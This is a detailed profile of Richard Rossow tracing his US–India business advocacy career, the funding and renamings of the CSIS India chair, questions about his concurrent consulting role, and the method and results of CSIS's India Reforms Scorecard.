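# Richard Rossow: from US–India business advocacy to the India chair at CSIS

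## Career in business advocacy, 1998–2014

Richard Rossow is an American specialist in US–India economic relations. Since 2014 he has held the India chair at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan, nonprofit policy research organization in Washington. There he follows and rates India's economic reforms. From 1998 to 2014 he worked for businesses that wanted some of those reforms, which is relevant to his later assessments of them.

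His first employer in the field was the US-India Business Council (USIBC), which lobbies for companies trading and investing between the two countries. It began in 1975 at the request of both governments, according to *Trusted Information Management* (Cooney, 2007), a paper that USIBC member companies paid for. By 2007 the council represented 250 of the largest US companies investing in India, along with some large Indian ones. It brings executives together with officials and presses both governments for economic reform. The council now describes itself, on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S.-India Business Council* page, as making business between the two countries "easier, more efficient, and more profitable."

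Much of that lobbying concerns foreign investment caps. A cap is the largest share of a company that Indian law lets foreigners own, and it varies widely by sector. In *Assessing the Investment Climate and Improving Market Access in Financial Services*, Rossow (2013) told a US Senate subcommittee that foreigners could then own all of an asset management company, 74% of a private bank, 26% of an insurer and 20% of a state-owned bank. Where the cap is below 100%, a foreign company has to find Indian partners to own the rest.

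Large companies also lobby for themselves through a government affairs office. Its staff track laws and regulations that affect the business, warn managers of changes, and argue the company's case to ministers, legislators and regulators. Rossow worked in both a trade group and a company government affairs office before he became a consultant.

### The US-India Business Council, 1998–2008

Rossow earned his BA at Grand Valley State University in Michigan. He studied Russian, according to the CV version of *Richard Rossow*, a profile from McLarty Associates, the Washington consultancy he later joined. He worked at the US–India Business Council (USIBC) for ten years, starting in 1998.

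Rossow's biographies give the same dates and describe the same work for his time at the council, but they differ on his title. CSIS calls him deputy director, as does *Rick Rossow*, an older biography on the site of ITIF, a Washington technology policy institute. McLarty Associates' *Richard Rossow* gives "Director of Operations", as do two press reports of his move to CSIS in January 2014, Business Standard's *Richard Rossow named India chair of US think tank* and an article by Chitnis in the American Bazaar. He may have held the two titles in succession, or one may be a loose rendering of the other.

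Rossow managed five of the council's policy groups, in which member companies from one industry agree on what they want from government. His groups covered energy, information technology, insurance, media and entertainment, and telecommunications. He spent about two months of each year in India, leading trade missions, holding conferences and meeting companies. During his time the council grew from 4 staff to 16 and opened offices in New York, San Francisco and New Delhi. McLarty Associates and ITIF both call him "instrumental" in that growth. The figures and the credit come from biographies that employers and hosts publish to recommend a person, and the 2014 press reports largely repeat the same material.

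McLarty also says that Rossow specialized in data privacy and cyber security law, energy contract disputes, television regulations, and the tax treatment of outsourced services, but the firm does not describe what he did in any particular case. The disputes are easier to document and give a fair idea of what USIBC's members wanted from India in those years.

The tax dispute is a good example because it depended on a single rule. If an American bank hires a contractor in India to run its call center, the contractor pays Indian tax on its own profit. Under Indian law and tax treaties, India can also tax part of the bank's profit if the bank has a "permanent establishment" in the country, meaning a taxable presence such as a branch, a sales office or certain kinds of agent. The Income Tax Department's *Circular No. 1/2004*, issued on January 2, 2004, set out how the Indian tax authorities would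 apply this rule to outsourcing.

The circular separated core work from incidental work. That February, Business Standard explained that if a foreign firm outsourced its core, revenue-generating activities to an Indian unit that served customers abroad, a considerable portion of its profit from those customers would count as earned in India. The tax still applied only where the Indian unit amounted to a permanent establishment. But a company could now face an Indian claim on profits from customers whose only contact with India was by telephone, and the size of the claim would depend on what an official considered "core". Mondaq's *Business Process Outsourcing to India* mentioned reports that multinationals were already reconsidering plans to move call centers there.

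Outsourcing companies lobbied hard against the circular. In August the department released a draft replacement. Rediff's *Foreign firms get BPO tax breather* (2004) attributed the change to "hectic lobbying" by the industry but noted that companies did not get the complete exemption they had wanted. The Income Tax Department issued the final text, *Circular No. 5/2004* (2004), on September 28. According to a law firm note, Nishith Desai Associates' *Outsourcing* (2004), the new circular withdrew the January one and with it the distinction between core and incidental work. This removed the part of the rule that was hardest to predict but left the ordinary test, under which a foreign company owed Indian tax only if the outsourcing unit was its permanent establishment.

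In energy, the dispute over the Dabhol power plant was much longer and more bitter. The 2,184-megawatt gas-fired plant, on the coast of Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, cost $2.9 billion. Enron owned 65% of it, Bechtel and General Electric 10% each, and the state's electricity board, which was also the plant's customer, the remaining 15%, according to the House Committee on Government Reform minority staff's *Background on Enron's Dabhol Power Project* (2002). The plant closed in June 2001 amid a dispute between its owners and the state government over payment and the contract. That month Alan Larson, a US undersecretary of state, warned at a USIBC meeting that the dispute was "casting a cloud over India's investment climate", as Rediff reported. After Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, American officials kept arguing that India had to honor contracts whoever the other party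 was. Bechtel, which had bought some of Enron's shares, continued its litigation until 2005, when it dropped the case and sold its 42.5% stake to a company backed by the Indian government, according to a press report that the India Resource Center reposted.

A smaller dispute concerned India's rules for "downlinking" satellite channels, which means receiving and distributing them in the country. A group of mainly American broadcasters asked the US ambassador, David Mulford, to help soften the rules after they had taken effect, according to *Foreign b’casters seek US ambassador Mulford help to dilute Indian downlink norms*, a report on the trade site Indiantelevision.com.

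On data privacy, the companies instead tried to help write the rules. American firms that sent customer records to Indian contractors needed assurance that the contractors would protect them. In 2007 India's software industry association, NASSCOM, was setting up a self-regulatory body, the Data Security Council of India. Cooney's paper advised the new body on its design, mainly recommending that Indian contractors be bound by whatever privacy promises their foreign clients had made to customers. It also proposed that the body start by admitting companies with working privacy procedures, since this would take fewer resources than enforcing a detailed code of conduct. These proposals suited USIBC's members, who would get a standard they could cite to customers at home without a new Indian statute.

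### New York Life and the insurance cap, 2008–2012

In 2008 Rossow moved to New York Life, an American life insurer, where his last position was head of international governmental affairs. His job was to plan for mergers and acquisitions abroad and to lobby. According to InsuranceNewsNet's announcement of his later appointment, *Richard Rossow Joins CSIS as Wadhwani Chair in U.S.-India Policy Studies*, he "sought to influence regulations in the company's overseas markets, especially India."

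India mattered to New York Life because of Max New York Life, its joint venture with the Indian company Max India. Informa Insurance News 24's *New York Life Highlights Potential of Indian Market* noted that New York Life owned 26% of the venture, the most that the law allowed a foreign insurer. The cap limited both its share of any profits and the capital it could contribute. A young life insurer needs repeated injections of capital as it grows. For every 100 rupees of new share capital, New York Life could supply 26, and Indian shareholders had to find the other 74. If they could not, the venture had to grow more slowly.

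Foreign insurers wanted the limit on foreign ownership raised to 49%. New York Life could then have supplied nearly half of the new capital and taken a similar share of the profit, while remaining the minority owner. India had ended the state monopoly on life insurance in 1999 by opening the market to private companies, and by 2009 premiums had risen from 2.15% of the economy to 4.6%, according to Rossow.

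The campaign was several years old when he joined the company. In February 2005 American, British and other insurers and their associations wrote to India's commerce minister, worried that India would leave the increase out of its offer in world trade talks. PropertyCasualty360's *Insurers Seek More Access to India* (2005) reported that India's finance minister and its insurance regulator already supported a 49% cap. Ministers could change most foreign investment caps themselves, but the insurance cap was set by statute, so Parliament had to pass an amendment to raise it. The government announced in 2004 that it would seek one, but nine years later, as Rossow told the Senate subcommittee, Parliament had still not approved it.

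Insurers therefore had to persuade legislators that the change would help India as well as themselves. One argument was that more foreign money in insurance could help finance infrastructure such as roads and power stations. Life insurers collect premiums for decades before they pay most claims, so they look for equally long investments and would buy the long-term Indian bonds that could fund these projects. Oneindia's *New York Life Intl Chairman joins USIBC* reported that Indra Nooyi, who chaired USIBC, made this case in November 2008, when the head of New York Life's international business joined the council's board. The argument is plausible, but it does not show that the capital had to be foreign, and it came from people with a stake in the answer.

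An Indian parliamentary standing committee reported against the industry's position. In a joint letter written after November 2011 (Insurance Europe's *Letter on the introduction of India's Insurance Act amendments*), a group of insurers' associations disputed the committee's view of how well global insurers were regulated and asked the government to bring the bill to the floor.

One of the signatories was the American Council of Life Insurers, whose India committee Rossow chaired at some point during his New York Life years. He also chaired the insurance and pensions committee of USIBC, his former employer, and the India committee of the Coalition of Service Industries, a lobby for American service exporters. Someone in those three posts would have helped decide what American insurers asked of India and how. Inside the joint venture, he set up what McLarty Associates calls a "full-fledged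 government affairs unit". The information about the chairmanships, the unit and his personal role in pushing for the higher cap comes from McLarty's biography of him. CSIS says only that he "helped manage the firm's policy issues in India".

Parliament raised the cap to 49% in 2015, and Insurance Journal (2015) reported that May that foreign insurers welcomed the change. An industry representative quoted there said forecasts of the resulting investment ranged from $2 billion to $10 billion, which suggests the amount was very uncertain. It would be hard to credit any one lobbyist with the vote, since insurers on two continents had asked for the change for a decade, Indian ministers had wanted it for longer, and it passed under a new government. New York Life had apparently left India by then, since Rossow's 2013 list of American insurers there includes only MetLife, Prudential, American International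 Group and Liberty.

The limit on foreign ownership of Indian insurers kept rising and had reached 74% by July 2025. The government told the Lok Sabha (2025), the lower house of Parliament, that if the limit were removed, foreign insurers would no longer have to find Indian partners to hold the other 26%. Foreigners may now own all of an Indian insurer, according to Skadden's *India’s Landmark Insurance Sector Reforms* (2026). Insurance was among the reforms Rossow later scored at CSIS.

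### McLarty Associates, from 2012

Rossow joined McLarty Associates in 2012 as its director for South Asia, leading the firm's work for clients in India and neighboring countries. Neither McLarty nor CSIS names those clients in its biography of him, but he told a Senate subcommittee on September 25, 2013, that he represented financial companies doing business in India. He said the views in his testimony were his own.

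The testimony, which deals mostly with subjects other than caps, is the fullest statement of Rossow's thinking from before he joined CSIS. India's currency was then slumping, and there was much talk of stalled reform. Rossow responded that American executives were still investing, and pointed to record US goods exports to India of $22.1 billion in 2012. He also acknowledged that total foreign direct investment had fallen 34% that year, and that nobody could say how much of the investment was American because so much money reached India through Mauritius and Singapore.

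He worried most about sudden regulation. His main example was unit-linked plans, which are life insurance policies that invest the customer's premiums. They made up around 85% of life insurance sales. In 2010, after two regulators fought over who should oversee these plans, the finance ministry had the insurance regulator impose strict new terms. Insurers' fees fell and agents' commissions halved. There was no public consultation, and companies had to withdraw every existing plan and submit new ones, so for a week nobody in India sold any. By 2012 premiums had fallen from 4.6% of the economy to 3.19%.

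Rossow blamed the fall on this change alone. The timing fits, but he gave no evidence to rule out other causes, and he had spent 2010 working for one of the insurers affected. He conceded that agents had sold some plans by promising unrealistic returns, but he objected that India had made the product less attractive instead of policing how agents sold it. A regulator might reply that agents oversold because commissions were high, in which case cutting commissions was the direct remedy. Customers may have been better off without some of the lost sales.

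He gave the senators three recommendations. The United States should push harder for an investment treaty, which on American terms would remove caps on foreign investment. It should shift its efforts toward India's existing goals, such as giving every citizen an identity number and a bank account. It should also court the leaders of India's states, whose parties could supply votes in the national Parliament. He had an example from his own industry, insurance. In 1999 a regional party from Andhra Pradesh had given its 29 votes to the bill that opened the industry, which was a key reason the insurance regulator had its headquarters in Hyderabad, the state's capital, while other financial regulators were in Mumbai or New Delhi. Four months after the hearing, CSIS announced his appointment to the India chair, and he kept his affiliation with McLarty.

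## The India chair at CSIS: funding, remit and names

A chair at a think tank is a senior post, usually named after a donor or someone the institution wants to honor. University chairs mostly support one professor's research and teaching, but the holder of a think tank chair commonly runs a small program with its own staff, events and publications. CSIS's *Our Donors* distinguishes gifts restricted to a project, unrestricted gifts, and gifts to the endowment, a fund whose investment returns help fund the institution. With its own endowment, a chair can continue after its donor loses interest instead of depending on yearly gifts.

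Institutions often name chairs after people close to them. In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, created a chair in honor of Ratan Tata, an Indian industrialist on its board (Carnegie Endowment, *Carnegie Establishes the Tata Chair for Strategic Affairs*, 2017). The India chair at CSIS also began with a trustee.

### A trustee's gift, 2011

In January 2011 Romesh Wadhwani, a Silicon Valley software entrepreneur on the CSIS board, set up the Wadhwani Chair in U.S.-India Policy Studies. The Wadhwani Foundation, which he had founded with his wife, Kathleen, funded it. Rediff's *US millionaire Wadhwani sets up India chair at CSIS* (2011) described his company, Symphony Technology Group, as a group of nine software and service firms with combined revenue of over $2.5 billion, but gave no figure for the gift.

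The chair replaced the CSIS South Asia Program, which Teresita Schaffer, a former diplomat, had headed since it began in 1998. The change narrowed the subject, at least in name, from a region that includes Pakistan and Bangladesh to India and its relations with the United States. Schaffer left to work as a consultant, partly for McLarty Associates, the firm Rossow joined the next year, so CSIS and the firm were already drawing on the same small group of South Asia specialists.

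Karl Inderfurth, the first holder, came from government, journalism and teaching rather than business. He was assistant secretary of state for South Asian affairs from 1997 to 2001, under President Clinton, and had earlier worked for ABC News, including as its Moscow correspondent. He joined CSIS after ten years as a professor at George Washington University.

The chair would assess policy and strategic issues between the United States and India, with special emphasis on speeding up India's economic development. It would also cover energy security, climate change, regional security and India's role in the world. Business was involved from the start. In April 2011 the chair and the Confederation of Indian Industry, a business association, held a discussion of the two governments' upcoming strategic dialogue, which Inderfurth moderated. CSIS's *The U.S.-India Strategic Dialogue* (2011) lists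 three guests: a former Indian ambassador to Washington, the head of the confederation, and the chairman of the manufacturer Godrej and Boyce.

Inderfurth was also to work with a partner chair in New Delhi, at the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), an economics think tank. ICRIER started its program in September 2011, also with Wadhwani Foundation money, under Hemant Krishan Singh, a former Indian ambassador to Japan, Indonesia and Colombia. The program aimed, among other things, to make Indian perspectives better known in the United States and to support particular agreements, including the bilateral investment treaty that Rossow would recommend to a US Senate subcommittee in 2013. The foundation was therefore funding programs with overlapping goals in both capitals. This made cooperation easier, but agreement between the two programs is weaker evidence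 for a policy than agreement between two institutions with separate backers.

### Rossow's appointment and the return to economics

Inderfurth's term ended in 2013, and CSIS announced Rossow as his successor in January 2014. Inderfurth stayed on as a senior adviser. CSIS president John Hamre said the relationship between the two countries was "at a crossroads" and explained the choice by saying "We need to refocus on economics" if the partnership was to become truly strategic. Business Standard also quoted Wadhwani, who praised Rossow's "real-world experience" and said no other Washington think tank focused as much on the US–India economic relationship.

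On paper, the chair's shift toward economics in 2014 was one of degree, since CSIS had also stressed India's economic development in 2011, although Hamre's word "refocus" implies that economics had slipped. The 2014 remit made economics the chair's main business, with a focus on policies to speed up India's development and the commercial relationship with the United States. Political and strategic issues remained, but CSIS no longer listed climate change, energy or regional security by name. The change of person was clearer, as a business advocate replaced a former diplomat.

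CSIS wrote in a 2023 job advertisement, *Senior Fellow / Fellow (Indian Energy and Climate Policy)*, that the chair had begun in 2011 with a strong focus on commercial ties and India's economic reforms. That description is narrower than what CSIS announced when the chair began, and it fits Rossow's tenure better than Inderfurth's.

According to the advertisement, the new fellow would join funded projects on electric vehicles, green hydrogen and private companies' role in distributing electricity, and would travel to India's states to build relationships with officials. CSIS called the role "engagement-oriented, rather than academic", with workshops, visits and technical exchanges as its usual products. A program like this depends on the goodwill of the officials it works with, and could lose access if it criticized them harshly in public. This constrains the chair's independence regardless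 of who its donors or consulting clients are.

The wording of the remit also moved toward advocacy. In 2011 and 2014 CSIS called the chair an independent platform from which to "assess" issues. By July 2024, CSIS's *Chair in U.S.-India Policy Studies* described it as an independent platform "to pursue policy changes that strengthen bilateral ties". The chair's holders may have worked much the same way throughout, but the program's papers are best read as arguments for closer economic ties as well as analyses of them.

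According to CSIS's *Chair on India and Emerging Asia Economics*, the chair still leads the center's work on India but now covers emerging economies across Asia, with US economic security among its aims. It also tries to connect Indian policymakers with other countries of the Global South. The 2023 advertisement had already mentioned exchanges between India and Indonesia on electric vehicle policy.

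The chair's extended remit is so far more visible in its title than in its output. Of the ten latest items on the chair's page in late November 2026, nine were about India, and the other was a commentary by several CSIS scholars on President Trump's trip to Asia. Rossow's CSIS biography uses the new title but still describes his job as promoting business "between the two countries", a phrase that better suited the old title, which named only the United States and India.

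The chair still covers security. CSIS lists US–India defense trade among its subjects, along with the practical work of the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia). But CSIS's organization reflects Hamre's choice of emphasis. A CSIS site menu groups the India chair with programs on economics, energy and technology, while the chairs for Japan, Korea and Australia are listed with the regional programs.

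### Three names for one post

The post was first called the Wadhwani Chair in U.S.-India Policy Studies, then the Chair in U.S.-India Policy Studies, and later the Chair on India and Emerging Asia Economics. CSIS does not appear to have announced or explained either change, but dated sources that use each name narrow down when the changes happened.

CSIS dropped "Wadhwani" from the name of Rossow's chair between January and November 2023, probably by June. Rossow signed CSIS's *U.S.-India 2+2 Ministerial Dialogue*, a short commentary on a meeting of the two countries' foreign and defense ministers, as Wadhwani Chair in April 2022. CSIS's latest known use of the donor's name for the post is in *The United States’ 2023 Agenda for Building a Stronger Relationship with India*, which cites visa waiting times as of January 12, 2023. That June, a week before Prime Minister Narendra Modi's state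 visit to Washington, a CSIS vice president introduced Rossow to reporters as "chair in U.S.-India policy studies", according to the transcript in CSIS's *Press Briefing*, but the speaker may have shortened the title. The job advertisement, which a careers site reposted on November 27, 2023, has the shorter name in its heading.

During those months Wadhwani made another large gift to CSIS, a $5 million commitment to support the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, which CSIS (2023) announced on April 3, 2023. The center studies how these technologies affect US national security. Its first director, Gregory Allen, had been director of strategy and policy at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The center is separate from the India chair, which the announcement did not mention. Neither CSIS nor Wadhwani seems to have said that the new center and the renaming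 were connected, though the timing suggests they may have been.

It is also unclear whether his foundation still pays for the India chair. CSIS's *Foundation and Nonprofit*, an undated list of donors, puts the Wadhwani Foundation in the top band, for contributions of $250,000 and up. The list does not show whether the money supports the India chair, the AI center, both, or CSIS in general.

The current name, the Chair on India and Emerging Asia Economics, came into use between July 2024 and June 2025. The program's page still had the previous name in July 2024, and by June 2025 Nasscom, the Indian software industry association, had posted a speaker biography for a forum that year that gave Rossow's title under the current one. Undated CSIS pages don't reliably show when the name changed, because the center updates staff titles on old pages. For example, CSIS's *Deciphering India's State Elections*,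 a page for an event held around the state elections of late 2023, gives the moderator's affiliation under the previous name and the contact person's under the current one.

Outside CSIS, all three names for the chair are still in use, but the different titles do not mean that Rossow changed jobs. ITIF lists him as the Wadhwani Chair. South Asian Herald's *Richard M. Rossow, CSIS*, a page that carried a new article of his in November 2026, listed him as Chair in U.S.-India Policy Studies. McLarty Associates also uses that title in its biography of him, although a CV the firm uploaded in March 2024 still had the Wadhwani name, months after CSIS had stopped using it.

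### The McLarty post and the question of independence

Alongside the chair, Rossow is McLarty Associates' managing director for India and South Asia and leads the firm's practice there. The CSIS biography lists McLarty among his earlier jobs and adds only that he "retains his affiliation with the firm". This is accurate, but a reader could easily take McLarty for a past job with which he kept a loose tie. The introduction at the June 2023 briefing likewise presented his McLarty work as past experience. Neither organization's biography explains how he divides his time or whether both pay him.

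The CV from McLarty Associates also lists him on the US board of CUTS, a consumer and trade policy group in Jaipur, and on the board of the Swaniti Initiative, which works on development policy in India. These roles appear to be unpaid, though the CV does not specify the terms. The consultancy matters more for his independence because its clients can have money at stake in the policies he writes about.

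At CSIS he rates India's progress on economic reforms, recommends what Washington should ask of New Delhi, and meets Indian officials. He also works at McLarty for companies that may gain or lose from decisions on these matters. Someone in both posts might give extra weight to reforms that clients want, which would make his ratings harsher. He might also be lenient toward a government whose permission clients need, which would make the ratings kinder. An outsider therefore cannot assume which way any bias would run. Neither biography names the clients, so readers cannot compare a given paper with the clients' interests.

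There is a reasonable case for the arrangement. A person who deals with investors every week is likely to know which rules actually stop them, and Wadhwani praised that knowledge in 2014. Rossow has also favored opening India to foreign companies for his whole career. His agreement with a McLarty client on, say, foreign investment caps may therefore have nothing to do with the client's fee, though businesses paid his salary for most of his career.

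These influences are hard to tell apart in the January 2023 agenda, which set seven goals for US officials. Two would directly please American companies: a larger role for business in the Quad's projects, and a new forum for ambitious talks on trade and investment. Another goal, to cut the wait for a business or tourist visa appointment in India, then 472 days, would be welcome to companies and to a great many Indian families. All seven goals can be explained without a client's influence, and there seems to be no public evidence that McLarty's clients have shaped Rossow's work at CSIS.

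CSIS's *Ethics & Accountability* describes its scholars as independent, with a duty to tell the truth however controversial, and says CSIS has "strict conflict-of-interest policies and procedures" for staff and affiliates. It does not explain what those policies require. They may well cover Rossow's case, for instance by keeping him off papers that affect a client, but the public cannot check. Other assurances fit his position less closely. CSIS says it hires "former government and private-sector officials", but Rossow is a current consultant. It also says that it does not lobby or represent private interests before the US government, but this does not cover dealings with the Indian government or a scholar's work for another employer.

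CSIS commentaries also carry a notice that CSIS takes no specific policy positions and that the views are the authors' own, so Rossow does not have to follow an institutional position. The notice does not cover authors' outside work, and the note about Rossow at the end of the April 2022 commentary lists only his CSIS titles.

CSIS is more specific about money. In *Financial Information*, it promises a list of donors, updated each year, and a statement of any specific project support on the page for each publication or event. The list for the year to September 2025 covers gifts of $5,000 or more. The statement for the event on India's state elections credits "general contributions to CSIS", which rules out a dedicated sponsor but does not identify whose contributions paid for it. Readers can use these disclosures to look for a donor's influence, but not to answer the question about McLarty,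 because the firm's clients pay McLarty and would appear on the CSIS list only if they also gave to CSIS.

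## The India Reforms Scorecard: method and results

The India Reforms Scorecard is a CSIS website that lists 30 economic reforms India's national government could make and shows the status of each. CSIS has made a separate list for each of Narendra Modi's three terms as prime minister (2014–19, 2019–24 and 2024–29). The scorecard is Rossow's best-known work, and he bases his published judgments of Modi's economic record largely on it.

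Rossow's team started on the scorecard around April 2015, when commentators were reviewing Modi's first year in office. He told The American Bazaar (2015) that he found some of this commentary "relatively shallow" because the writers called for reforms without naming them. In *The Wadhwani Reform Scorecard*, its 2017 review of the results, CSIS complained that those who did name reforms usually named the same few, mainly land, labor and a national sales tax. CSIS launched the scorecard's site on November 12, 2015.

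### How CSIS makes the list

To compile the scorecard's list of reforms, CSIS staff first read the "wish lists" of business associations, economists, rating agencies and government bodies, and note how often each reform comes up. For the 2019 list, they then interviewed economists, policymakers and other experts and held workshops in Washington and New Delhi, according to CSIS's *India Reforms Scorecard 2.0 (2019-24)*. The workshop participants, all from outside the Indian government, narrowed the list and helped rate how hard each reform would be to enact.

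For the 2024 list, CSIS surveyed dozens of economists and business leaders, then cut the candidates to 30 with a "murder board", a panel that challenges each proposal to see which ones hold up. In *CSIS flags 26 pending India reforms in Scorecard 3.0*, Mullick (2026) quotes Aryan D'Rozario, an associate fellow with the India chair, using the term.

CSIS promises to update each list every month. It marks each reform as complete, partly done or untouched, but its labels have changed, and "incomplete", which meant untouched on the 2014–19 list, now means partly done. The 2024–29 list also sets out the criteria for each status. One item would require government bodies to assess the likely effects of a regulation before issuing it. CSIS marked this as partly done after the central bank and the securities regulator adopted such procedures in 2025. For the reform to count as complete, the cabinet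 would have to make the assessments mandatory and set up a unit in the prime minister's office to oversee them.

CSIS chose the 30 reforms because experts thought they could create jobs, "even if some of these reforms appear politically impossible", as it explained in *India's Economic Reforms* (2022). Press coverage has often missed that the reforms are not Modi's promises. The American Bazaar introduced the site as a check on Modi's campaign promises, and Counterview's *US thintank* (2016) described the 11 untouched reforms as "failures".

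### Results by term

The table gives CSIS's counts at several dates. The count of three complete reforms in November 2026 includes one missing from CSIS's published list.

| Term | Date | Complete | Partial | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–19 | May 2016 | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| 2014–19 | End of term | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| 2019–24 | June 2020 | 1 | 3 | 26 |
| 2019–24 | Mid-2022 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| 2019–24 | End of term | 6 | 5 | 19 |
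| 2024–29 | December 2025 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| 2024–29 | November 2026 | 3 | 1 | 26 |

Six of the nine reforms completed in 2014–19 came in the first year. By CSIS's dates, the government opened most of the railways to foreign investors in August 2014 and freed diesel prices in October. By April 2015 it had also lengthened the term of industrial licenses, eased the rules on foreign investment in construction, opened coal mining to private companies and stopped reserving any products for small manufacturers. The last three reforms were a bankruptcy code in May 2016, transparent auctions of telecom spectrum in October 2016, and the Goods and Services Tax (GST), which replaced most state and national sales taxes, in July 2017.

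CSIS seems to have revised this list along the way. In May 2016 it also counted six complete reforms, but not the same six. That count included spectrum auctions, which CSIS later dated to October 2016, and left out the end of the small-manufacturer restrictions. The 2016 version had an item on letting cities issue bonds, which is missing from the final list, CSIS's *India's Economic Reform Agenda (2014-2019)*. CSIS may have replaced one item with another.

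In the first year of Modi's second term, the government completed one reform, a cut in the corporate tax rate to 25%. Kriti Upadhyaya, who then maintained the scorecard, wrote in *To Reform India, Modi 2.0 Needs to Remember Modi 1.0’s Agenda* (The Diplomat, 2020) that politics had shifted to social questions such as the status of Kashmir and citizenship law.

CSIS's articles differ on the second year. In 2021, *India’s Erratic Pace of Economic Reforms* counted four reforms over the two years: the tax cut, majority foreign ownership in defense and in insurance, and a law on major ports. In 2023, *Crawling to the Finish Line on Big Reforms* counted one for the first year and four for 2020–21, a total of five. Four is the better figure because the earlier article names every reform and was written at the time. The fifth may have come shortly afterwards, or CSIS may have upgraded a partial reform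 later.

The discrepancy does not affect the final count. The total had reached six by mid-2022 and was still six when the term ended, with five more partly done, according to News India Times' *Leading Washington think-tank launches India Reforms Scorecard 3.0*. The 2021 article also overstates the early progress of Modi's first term, crediting it with eight reforms after two years, while CSIS's own completion dates give seven.

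Reform began even more slowly in the third term. After a year, CSIS had identified one partial reform, the new procedures at the central bank and the securities regulator, which were more the regulators' work than the government's. In August 2025, Rossow called the pace the slowest of the three terms in Business Today's *"NDA 3.0 has been relatively quiet on reforms," says economist Richard Rossow*. Business Today's *'Reduce duty inversion in Budget'* (2025) reported that the government had completed one reform by late December, a simplification of GST rates. In June 2026, Rossow moderated a webinar on the term's first two years with three speakers from outside CSIS.

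In November 2026 D'Rozario said that 26 reforms had not started and three were complete: the GST change; Jan Vishwas 2.0, which eases penalties for breaches of regulations; and the SHANTI Act, which opened nuclear power to private investment. But nuclear power is not on CSIS's published list, or among the 30 items that Business Today went through on December 30, 2025, ten days after the nuclear law received the president's assent (Theriot 2026, *When Shanti means nuclear energy*). Only two reforms on the published list are therefore complete. Either CSIS has since changed the list, or D'Rozario counted an important reform that was never on it.

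### One reform through three lists: foreign ownership of insurers

The insurance score shows how much an item's wording matters. Parliament raised the cap on foreign investment in insurers to 49% in March 2015, weeks before Rossow's team began compiling the first list. The item on that list was to allow more than 50%, so the increase earned only partial credit.

In *Scoring the Modi Government's Reform Program* (2019), CSIS also objected to the 2015 law's "onerous" new restrictions on management and control. Foreign insurers could previously control their joint ventures even with a minority stake, and the law took that right away. Rossow had lobbied for a higher cap while at New York Life, and a foreign insurer would be expected to raise this objection, but it is also a fair point about the law's effect. CSIS applied the 50% test to defense, railways and online retail as well as insurance.

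India allowed majority foreign ownership of insurers in Modi's second term. By mid-2021 CSIS had marked the reform complete based on the size of the permitted stake, although it thought the finance ministry had undercut the change with "damaging regulations" on insurers that had foreign investors.

The 2024–29 list has no insurance item. When the finance minister announced in February 2025 that the cap would rise again, Rossow welcomed the plan in CSIS's *Reforms- the Best Antidote to Conflict Caution*, but noted that not all the measures in her speech were on the list. India has since raised the cap to 100%, which has not changed the government's score. CSIS gave India partial credit for the first of its three increases, full credit for the second and none for the third. Rossow dropped insurance from the list while the cap was still below 100%, which suggests he was not using the scorecard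 to promote his old industry's interests.

### Counting changes to investment rules

Rossow's second measure of reform is a count of changes that loosen India's foreign investment rules. Most of these changes come in Press Notes, the notices the government uses to amend its investment policy. He also includes changes made by law, as in insurance. In BloombergQuint's *Modi At Eighty Percent To 2019* (2018), he counted 38 changes in Modi's first three years and only three in the fourth.

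The scorecard began with Modi, so it cannot compare him with earlier prime ministers, but this count can go back further. CSIS wrote in 2023 that the first-term pace was nearly double that of the governments of Atal Bihari Vajpayee (1998–2004) and Manmohan Singh (2004–14). It expected the second term to be the worst period for such changes since the mid-1990s. Yet in that term the government had further opened defense, telecommunications and insurance, all politically difficult sectors. A count of notices gives a minor amendment the same weight as any of these openings, and it leaves out steps that tightened the rules, such as the insurance restrictions.

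Rossow attributes the early burst to election timing. Reforms take years to produce growth and often cause pain at first, so a prime minister does best to make them long before the next vote. In the BloombergQuint article, he argued that Modi had learned from Vajpayee, whose reforms in telecommunications, insurance and information technology brought benefits only after he had left office.

The explanation fits 2014–19 but not the terms that followed. Modi won a larger majority in 2019 but completed only one reform in the following year, and he completed none in the year after the 2024 election. In *India's Growth Rebalancing*, former Indian finance secretary Arvind Mayaram argues instead that the government reacts to each crisis as it arrives. He points out that the 2019 corporate tax cut followed a crisis among non-bank lenders, and that the simpler GST rates came within weeks of a 50% US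 tariff in August 2025.

Rossow partly agrees, since he and CSIS attribute the second term's revival to the economic threat from Covid. Mayaram's account fits the period since 2019 better, though neither explanation predicts when the next reform will come.

Modi's third term may also have been slow because he lost his majority in 2024 and now governs in a coalition. Rossow doubts this explains much. He considers one of the main partners, the Telugu Desam Party, more favorable to reform than Modi's own party. CSIS's *An Uneventful 100 Days* (2024) noted that the Congress party began India's major reforms of 1991 with 244 seats, about as many as Modi's party has now. But Congress did so during a financial crisis, which is again Mayaram's point.

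### What the counts leave out

CSIS says that a list like the scorecard's "can never be absolutely definitive" and invites corrections. In 2017 it admitted that researchers had studied few of the possible reforms closely for their effect on growth, so the last few places on the list were bound to be debatable. The comparisons between terms have further problems that CSIS does not discuss.

CSIS has since written that it created the scorecard when Modi was first elected in 2014, but Rossow said in 2015 that the work began around April of that year. All six reforms credited to the first year were finished by April 10, 2015, so the compilers could have known about each of them when they chose the 30 reforms for the first list. A longer industrial license might not have made the list if nobody had yet granted one. The lists for later terms covered reforms still to come, and CSIS launched the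 2024 list the day after Modi's new term began. The gap between six reforms in the first year of one term and one or none in the others therefore probably exaggerates the slowdown. Hindsight is unlikely to be the only explanation, though, because the investment-rule count also shows a fast start and does not depend on a list chosen in advance.

Equal weighting also favors the early period. Extending a license from two years to seven counts as much as a national tax that required a constitutional amendment. CSIS rated four of the six first-year reforms as low in difficulty and two as medium. The two it rated high, GST and the bankruptcy code, came later. If low, medium and high-difficulty reforms earned one, two and three points, the first year would account for 8 of the term's 16 points, or half, instead of two thirds. These weights are arbitrary, and difficulty is a poor guide to economic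 benefit. The ratings can also change. CSIS rated opening online retail to foreign investors as low in difficulty on the 2014–19 list and high on the current one.

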